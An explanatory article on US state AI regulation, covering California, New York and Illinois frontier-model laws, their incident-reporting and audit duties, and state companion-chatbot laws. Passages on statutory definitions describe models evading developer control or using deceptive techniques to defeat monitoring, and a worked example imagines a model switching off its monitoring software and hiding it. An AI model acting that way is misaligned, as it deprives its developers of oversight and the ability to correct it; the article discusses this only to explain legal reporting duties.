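# State and Local Regulation of AI: Frontier-Model Laws, Rules on AI Behaviour and the Conflict with Federal Authority

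## What does it mean for a state to regulate AI, and why have states gone first?

US states regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, executive orders and lawsuits that govern how companies build AI and how people and businesses use it. Congress has passed no general statute on AI, so most American law written specifically for it comes from the states. California, New York and Illinois have imposed safety duties on the companies that build the most capable models. Far more states, under both parties, have written rules on narrower matters such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) or chatbots that talk to children. President Donald Trump's administration objects to much of this regulation. It has threatened to sue states and withhold federal money from them, and it has asked Congress to override state AI laws that do not fit its policy, as ABC News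 reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Lawyers call rules made below the national level sub-national regulation, and provinces and cities in other countries make them too.

### Federal and state power

The US Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers, including the power to regulate trade between the states. The Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people. Much of what remains is called the police power, a state's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its residents. A state can license doctors, inspect restaurants and punish fraud without needing specific permission from the federal Constitution. A state legislature that wants to regulate chatbots starts with the same authority.

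Federal law can override that rule. Under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Whether the federal law is valid is important in the AI dispute, because Congress needs a constitutional power to pass a statute and a federal agency needs authority from Congress to issue a regulation. Even without a conflicting federal statute, a state law can also be invalid if it violates the Constitution itself, for instance the First Amendment's protection of speech.

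A state's governor signs or vetoes bills that the legislature passes. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an early bill on large AI models, in September 2024. Governors can also direct their own agencies by executive order. In 2023 Newsom told California's agencies to work out what authority over AI they already had, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested. The attorney general, whom voters elect in most states, enforces state law in court, including consumer-protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and predates chatbots by decades.

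### Models, systems and the firms behind them

The model at the core of a modern AI product is a very large set of numbers, learned in training, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Bommasani and colleagues use the term foundation model for a model that takes a great deal of data and computing to produce and can be used in many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. State laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

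A system is the product a person uses, which combines a model with instructions, filters, an interface and tools. ChatGPT, for example, was a system that ran on the model GPT-4o. The same model can power a homework tutor, a legal assistant and a companion app, which behave quite differently. Older AI software mostly lacked this separation between model and system. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts general-purpose models with predictive ones, which developers design for a single task. If a company builds software only to score job applicants, a rule on the model and a rule on its use have nearly the same effect. The effects differ more for a general-purpose model, so a legislature has to choose whether to regulate the model or its uses.

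*2025 Enacted AI Laws* (MultiState, 2025) defines a developer as an organisation that builds an AI system, and a deployer as one that uses the system in its business. A clinic that puts another firm's chatbot on its website is therefore a deployer. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), warns deployers that most state AI laws hold them responsible, whatever their suppliers have promised. A company can be both a developer and a deployer, as Google is when it trains the Gemini models and offers them to the public as an app.

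Deciding whether the developer, the deployer or the user should carry the duty is harder than telling them apart. Suppose a chatbot gives false medical advice and a user acts on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the advice. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for state lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, applies to this case the idea from accident law that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. It concedes that reasonable people will disagree about who that is.

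### What a rule can target

The most useful way to classify the options comes from Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in May 2024, he divided regulation by whether it addresses the model, the use or the conduct. Model-level regulation puts frontier models under formal oversight and approval. Use-level regulation sets rules for AI in each setting where people apply it, such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. Conduct-level regulation, which Ball favoured, ignores the technology as far as it can. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster used, and legislators amend existing law only where AI has opened a gap.

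Ball's example was the European Union's AI Act, which bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. GPT-4o, which OpenAI demonstrated the day he wrote, could guess a person's mood through a phone camera, which raised the question of whether ChatGPT was now illegal in European schools. A teacher may lawfully read a pupil's face, so a rule on conduct would not stop ChatGPT from doing the same. Ball was answering Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who had argued that rules on use tend to reach much further than rules on the technology. Hammond replied under the post that rules on conduct are broad too, and that preferring them is no argument against using a computation threshold to single out a few frontier laboratories for oversight. He had a point, because a state can prosecute AI-assisted fraud and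 also ask those laboratories for safety reports.

MultiState's *Three Approaches to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published soon after Ball's post, sorts examples of state legislation into all three approaches. SB 1047 would have regulated at the model level by creating a state agency to oversee large models and certify that they complied. Utah's AI Policy Act regulates use by requiring psychologists, nurses, accountants and other licensed professionals to disclose that a client is dealing with generative AI. It also regulates conduct by barring businesses from using an AI system as an excuse for breaking consumer-protection law.

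A rule can also target the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that frontier statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly takes this approach. According to the law firm Taft's summary, firms that have trained a frontier model and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they handle severe risks.

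The remaining target is the behaviour of the AI system, meaning what it says, produces, decides or carries out. For example, a 2025 Maine law forbids a business to use a chatbot in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly discloses that it is not. This law does not fit neatly into Ball's categories. The conduct he had in mind was human conduct, under rules that read the same with or without AI, but human staff have no equivalent duty. Maine's rule applies wherever a chatbot may mislead consumers in this way, whereas Utah's disclosure rule depends on the profession or sector.

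Behaviour-based rules therefore fall into more than one of Ball's categories. They include conduct laws that depend on an AI output, such as bans on sexual deepfakes, and use laws that depend on what a system tells someone or decides about them, such as a ban on letting an algorithm alone deny medical care. They exclude duties that arise merely because AI is present in some setting, such as a duty to register every hiring tool. The boundary is not sharp, and one statute often contains several kinds of rule.

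A rule on AI models or their makers applies to few companies, so a regulator can keep track of them. But a model that can discuss virology in detail may help somebody develop a vaccine or a weapon, and the rule has to cover the model as a whole. A rule on particular uses can treat those two cases differently, but somebody then has to watch a very large number of uses, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, and the job may fall to people with little money or reason to do it.

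### Why the states moved first

States were legislating on AI well before most people had used a chatbot. Illinois regulated AI in job interviews in 2019. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the states had one AI-related law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Most of that growth followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The federal government's main response to ChatGPT was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and which aimed to make AI safe and trustworthy. It set federal agencies to work on regulation, guidance for industry and international cooperation. It also required developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, and required owners of very large computing clusters to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power. An executive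 order is a president's instruction, so the next president can cancel it with a signature. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The revocation of Biden's order only partly explains why states have regulated AI, though accounts often begin there. States were already acting while the order was in full force. Colorado's governor signed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, and California's Senate passed SB 1047 within days, by 32 votes to 1. The revocation made state bills on frontier models more important because it removed the only federal reporting duty aimed at those models.

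Congress's inaction explains more, since it has lasted throughout. Members have introduced dozens of AI bills, but very few have become law. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, name one notable exception, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent. In 2025 Congress also rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI.

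State politicians have given similar reasons for acting. Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican in Ohio's House of Representatives, said in *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs* (Miller, 2025) that he would welcome a law from Congress but would not sit and "take the abuses that are going to happen" until it came. Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate in Virginia, was planning a chatbot bill after the governor vetoed her broader bill. More than 200 state lawmakers, from 48 states, joined a working group on AI policy that began in 2023. State lawmakers are not all hostile to AI. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 states had set up committees to study it, and that the 18 committees with published reports discussed its benefits more than its risks.

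### How much law there is

Counts of state AI bills differ by a factor of more than five because trackers define an AI bill differently. The broadest count, MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, includes bills on study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, counts only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI, and leaves out task forces, criminal codes and passing references. The National Conference of State Legislatures, whose figures appear in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), also tracks bills on the private sector but uses a broader definition. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's count of laws passed in 2026, which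 lists laws on data centres separately. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, gives a broad total of this year's bills.

| Count | Period | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, all AI-related bills | 2024 | 635 in 45 states | 99 |
| MultiState, all AI-related bills | 2025 | 1,208 in 50 states | 145 |
| State legislatures' conference, private sector, in IAPP | 2025 | 589 in all states, the capital and two territories | not given |
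| Future of Privacy Forum, private sector, narrow | 2025 | 210 in 42 states | 20, including bills awaiting signature |
| Brennen, AI laws without data centres | 2025 | not given | 159 in 46 states |
| Brennen, AI laws without data centres | 2026, to 1 July | not given | 109 in 29 states |
| Engine, all AI-related bills | 2026 session | more than 1,500 in 45 states | not given |

The White House has cited some 1,200 state AI bills as proof that companies face a patchwork of rules. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank, replied that few of them passed. Even fewer bind AI companies. MultiState reviewed the 136 laws that states had enacted by November 2025 and found that 110 put no duty on private developers or deployers as such. Of these, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 bound only public bodies and 26 imposed no duties on anyone. Only one of the 136, SB 53, regulated the developers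 of frontier models, though New York added its RAISE Act that December and Illinois its SB 315 in 2026.

An enacted law may also never take effect. Colorado's 2024 law was counted as a landmark in tallies of state legislation while legislators postponed it to June 2026, and in May 2026 they repealed and replaced it (LexBlog, 2026).

States have kept passing AI laws at a similar pace despite federal pressure, though fewer states are taking part. By 1 July 2025, 39 states had enacted 121 AI laws, compared with 29 states and 109 laws by the same date in 2026. Ten of the states with no new law, including California, were still in session then, so the gap will have narrowed since. Brennen thinks the administration's threats may have deterred some states, but found no clear pattern by party or by the amount of federal broadband money at stake.

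### Whether states may, whether they should, and whether it works

Arguments about these laws often mix up two questions that call for different evidence: whether a state may regulate frontier models, which is a constitutional matter for judges, and whether it should, which is a matter of policy. The policy question depends on who understands the risk, who answers to the people exposed to it, and what fifty sets of rules would cost. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology and communications firms, complains that differing definitions and obligations raise the cost of compliance and make new products harder to develop. That supports a national rule, but it does not show that any state has exceeded its powers, since a costly law can be valid. Nor does a respectable aim make a law valid. Federal courts have blocked laws in California and Hawaii that were meant to protect elections from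 deepfakes, on free-speech grounds.

State officials, like industry, mix the question of what states have the power to do with the question of what they should do. When 24 attorneys general from both parties opposed a possible move by the Federal Communications Commission to displace state AI laws, they cited the Tenth Amendment and also argued that states are the first to respond when consumers complain, according to JD Supra's *AI Law Center January 2026 Updates* (2026). The amendment bears on the question of power, but experience with complaints is relevant only to what states should do, because it cannot expand their constitutional power.

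The rules work if they change what companies do and make people safer as a result. Even a valid and sensible law can fail to do this. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a requirement may go unenforced if no agency has the legal authority, technical expertise and budget to check compliance, and that the likelihood of getting caught deters violations far more than the size of the fine.

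## What do the state laws on frontier models require?

The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The laws don't let officials block a release on the grounds that the model looks dangerous. California's first attempt at a frontier law was much more demanding.

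### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million of computing to train. It also covered fine-tuned models (existing models trained further for a particular purpose) starting at 10^25 FLOP and $10 million.

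Most of the duties would have applied before training began. The developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and build the capability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the model, according to the bill's digest on the legislative tracker LegiPlex. It would have had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol while the model was available and for five years afterwards, and show it to the attorney general. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on the operators of large computing clusters, with the operators having to check who their customers were.

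The shutdown duty, widely known as the kill switch, was among the bill's most controversial parts. It covered copies and modified versions of a model as well as the original. CSIS found that European legislators never considered a similar duty while negotiating the EU's AI Act. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes one.

Governor Newsom gave a different reason for his veto in September 2024. He wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. That objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, drops the lower threshold for fine-tuned models, and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue. The two bills differ far more in what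 they require of developers than in which models they cover.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation of models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the report into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

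### How California's text spread

SB 53 passed the California Senate by 37 votes to 0. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported it. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and other business groups asked for changes. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement.

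New York followed the blueprint reluctantly. Its legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the compromise, in which Hochul signed the legislature's bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would then amend it. The amending act, which she signed on 27 March 2026, repeals the original article before it could take effect and replaces it with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

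Illinois's SB 315 met less opposition. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, although its two most demanding duties start a year later. Long passages match California's law word for word.

### Which developers the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Performing that many would take roughly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training in stages.

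Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer and has a few basic duties. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 originally set the threshold at $100 million, but its sponsors raised it in response to opposition.

A fixed count of operations is a rough measure of danger. In its findings for SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature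 decides whether to adopt them.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The definition of catastrophic risk is also common to all three laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

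- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not cover harm from information people could readily find elsewhere, or the lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Discrimination, mass manipulation and slow economic harm are also outside the definition, however many people they affect.

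Developers must report critical safety incidents. The laws list four kinds, and the first three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) "that results in death or bodily injury", harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control that kills or injures somebody. California's legislators narrowed the list in this way late in the process. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt.

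The remaining kind of incident does not require an injury. It occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat the company's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Both conditions leave room for judgement. Developers routinely run tests that tempt models to deceive them, and without the first condition the state would receive too many reports of successful tests. The second condition is harder to apply because the company has to judge how much more likely its own product has made a catastrophe.

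### Safety frameworks and disclosures

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which the statutes call a frontier AI framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it weighs the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the response to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

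The statutes let the company decide what goes in its safety policy, including how much risk is unacceptable and which tests to run. But they require the developer to "comply with" its own framework, so breaking the framework breaks the law. SB 53's findings acknowledge that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so the main change for them is that their promises have become enforceable. A weakness of this approach is that a company can limit its obligations by promising little. New York's text is slightly stricter because it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" them.

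John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against letting a regulator reject a hopelessly vague framework. None of the three laws expressly gives a regulator that power.

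When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must provide a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in the system card, the technical document most of them already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what they removed and why.

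Companies often use a model internally for months before they sell it, and a report published at release comes too late to reveal what happened in that time. The laws therefore require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. An earlier version of Wiener's bill would have made these assessments public, but the final text keeps them confidential and exempts them from public-records requests.

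### Reporting, whistleblowers and enforcement

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. Hochul proposed the same for New York, but legislators won a 72-hour deadline, which can start when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) counts this among the legislators' significant gains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also sets a 72-hour deadline, although CSIS lists Illinois with California at 15 days. All three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

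A developer can meet the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has designated one. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rule also required comparable independent audits.

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. California's legislators removed contractors from the protection before the final vote. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. CSIS considers this a missed opportunity because such protection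 is cheap and effective.

Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large developers of frontier models to register. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Failing to file carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. The requirement is a little like licensing, but companies are penalised for missing or false information and unpaid fees, regardless of how safe their models are. New York's regulator, an office inside the Department of Financial Services, has the widest powers of the three states' regulators. It can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements (New York State Assembly, 2026).

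Each state's attorney general brings the cases, and private citizens cannot sue under the New York and Illinois acts. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 had proposed $10 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
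| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Ten topics, yearly review | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics as California |
| Report at release | Basic facts; risk summaries from large developers | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
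| Internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
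| Whistleblowers | Employees who handle incident risk | No provision | Employees who handle incident risk |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with fees | Every year, with fees |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
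| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Independent audits in Illinois

Legislators in all three states considered requiring independent checks, but only Illinois kept the requirement. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required audits from 2030, but its sponsors removed them to reduce opposition. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar requirement, which CSIS says met fierce resistance from industry before it was dropped. Both laws now only require large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

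In Illinois, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with people who understand frontier-model safety. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

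The Illinois auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and disclosures, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer that fully follows a weak framework should pass. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* therefore overstates the scope of these audits when it calls them "safety audits of frontier AI models". They still fill a gap, because California and New York have no routine way to check that a company follows its framework and must wait for an employee or an accident to reveal a violation.

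### Two developers and one incident

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model using 3×10^26 FLOP and offer it in all three states in March 2028. Alder's revenue in 2027 was $700 million and Birch's was $300 million, and neither has affiliates. Both are frontier developers, but only Alder is a large frontier developer.

| Duty | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic report when releasing a model | All three states | All three states |
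| Report critical safety incidents | All three states | All three states |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All three states | All three states |
| Do not retaliate against whistleblowers | California, Illinois | California, Illinois |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | All three states | None |
| Summarise risk assessments at release | All three states | None |
| Send summaries on internal use | All three states | None |
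| Run an anonymous internal channel | California, Illinois | None |
| Register and pay fees | New York, Illinois | None |
| Hire an independent auditor | Illinois | None |

The two models may be equally capable of helping somebody build a weapon, but the public would learn how Alder assessed that danger and might learn nothing from Birch. Birch would have the same duties as Alder if it belonged to a group whose combined revenue was over $500 million. Even below that threshold, Birch must report incidents, but these acts provide no fine if it fails to, because the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

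Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March, Alder's engineers find evidence in logs from ordinary use that the model has been switching off its monitoring software and hiding this, in a way that makes a serious cyberattack more likely. The evidence is enough for a reasonable belief that this is a critical safety incident. They confirm the incident at 9 a.m. on Friday 10 March.

The company must report to Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March, before Alder is certain. New York's 72 hours run from a determination "or" from a reasonable belief, and the law does not specify which applies, so a careful company would use the earlier date and report by Thursday too. California's 15 days run from discovery, so the report is due by 21 March if discovery was on Monday, or by 25 March if discovery is counted from confirmation. If the engineers had found on Monday morning that someone's life was in imminent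 danger, they would have had until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to alert an appropriate authority. Birch would face the same deadlines.

### How the state laws compare with other frameworks

CSIS compared nine frameworks in a study that runs to June 2026. Six are state measures: SB 1047, the three enacted laws, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a model transparency law that Anthropic proposed.

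Under all nine, a developer assesses the risks of its models, takes steps to reduce them, and keeps a safety framework that it publishes in some form. Nearly all also require security for model weights. CSIS attributes the similarity to a small group of companies, academics and campaign groups that advised governments on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, backed SB 1047 and then chaired the group that wrote the European code's measures on reducing technical risks. This agreement is weaker evidence that the measures work than it would be if nine bodies had reached it independently. The shared measures also partly reflect what companies would accept, since the stricter proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice passed.

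The frameworks differ mostly in scope, and the EU's is broader than that of any enacted state law. The EU's code is voluntary, but it explains how developers can meet binding duties in the AI Act. The Act's heaviest duties start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, and the EU's AI Office can designate smaller models for the same duties. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. More models have probably passed 10^26 FLOP since then.

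The European code also covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation, which the state laws leave out, and it defines incidents more broadly. If a frontier model disrupted a city's power supply, causing $300 million of damage but no injuries, the code would require the developer to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. In the three states, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the statutes describe. New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline than the code for reporting a death, three days instead of ten, but only if the death meets their definition of an incident.

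Requirements for outside review are harder to compare because CSIS discusses audits and evaluations together. The European code requires outside experts to evaluate the model itself, unless it resembles one already accepted as safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Illinois requires an outside check on the company's compliance, so a developer could pass one review and fail the other.

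Michigan's HB 4668 would impose an audit requirement like Illinois's, but its thresholds are based on spending. It would cover developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing for their models over 12 months, and any of their models that cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold is meant to catch cheap but capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The bill's definition of catastrophe starts at 100 casualties, and developers would decide whether and how to report incidents. Massachusetts's S. 2630 follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds, the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and no compulsory audit. Both bills were still at an early stage in June 2026.

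## What do the state laws on AI behaviour require?

State laws on AI behaviour apply to many companies that have never trained a model. They cover what chatbots say to teenagers, whether software may act as a therapist, which images a tool may produce and how algorithms sort job applicants. They also differ in what the state has to prove. An intent test depends on the company's purpose, a design test on the safeguards it built, and an outcome test on what the system did or how it affected people. Much of the dispute over Colorado's law was about whether a company should be held responsible for outcomes it never intended.

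### Companion chatbots in New York and California

A companion chatbot keeps up a relationship with its user over many conversations, as a friend or partner might. New York regulated these products first, in a few paragraphs of a budget bill, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025). California followed in October 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, which took effect in January 2026.

The two states define a companion differently. New York's definition requires a system to remember earlier conversations and use them to personalise later ones, ask unprompted emotional questions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. California's is based on capability, covering a system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

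A general assistant such as ChatGPT can hold that kind of conversation, so California's law probably covers it. Under New York's law, its maker could argue that the product doesn't ask unprompted questions about feelings, or that it is exempt because it is "primarily designed and marketed" for research and efficiency. California exempts only bots used solely for purposes such as customer service, research or technical help. The difference matters because people confide in general assistants too. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, had been talking to ChatGPT.

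In both states the duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the companion available to users, which may not be the company that trained the model. The law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that businesses which license a chatbot from a supplier may know little about what it can do or have little control over it.

New York requires operators of AI companions to tell every user that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires operators to tell adults this only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, so a companion that is obviously a cartoon robot might never need the notice.

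New York and California both require companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring these users to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline. In New York, it must also include "reasonable efforts" to detect them. In California, it must be designed to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and the operator must publish details of the protocol online.

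Both statutes regulate how a company designs its safeguards. A company with no protocol breaks the law even if no one is hurt, while a company with a reasonable one has a good defence even if it misses a user in danger. Legislators had some reason to choose this approach, because no filter catches every user in danger, and a law that punished each miss might push companies to end any conversation that mentioned sadness. But neither statute sets a standard of accuracy, so a poor detector may be enough to comply until a court or the attorney general objects.

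From July 2027, California's operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and giving the number of crisis referrals they issued. The office will publish the data. The referral numbers will be hard to interpret because a company that doubles its referrals may have more users in distress, a better detector or more users overall, and the law doesn't require the figures that would distinguish these explanations.

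California adds duties that apply when the operator knows a user is a minor. The operator must disclose that the user is talking to AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The knowledge requirement weakens these duties, because a company that never asks about age has less to comply with. New York's companion law has no separate duties for minors, although a bill in the New York State Senate sought to prohibit companion features considered unsafe for them.

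New York's attorney general enforces its law and can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, about $5.5 million over a year. California's law, SB 243, lets injured users sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If a company failed to give 50,000 minors one required reminder each, the statutory minimum would come to $50 million, but each minor would have to show that the violation injured them. That may be difficult for a missing reminder and much easier for a missing crisis protocol. SB 243 also leaves existing legal remedies in place, so families can still sue for negligence or product liability.

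### The chatbot laws of 2026

By June 2026, eleven states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers, according to *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). They were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii's legislature had sent a similar bill to the governor, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one. Eichen and Leong, who advise companies on AI law, stress that the laws are more alike than different. Most require disclosure, a crisis protocol and protection for minors.

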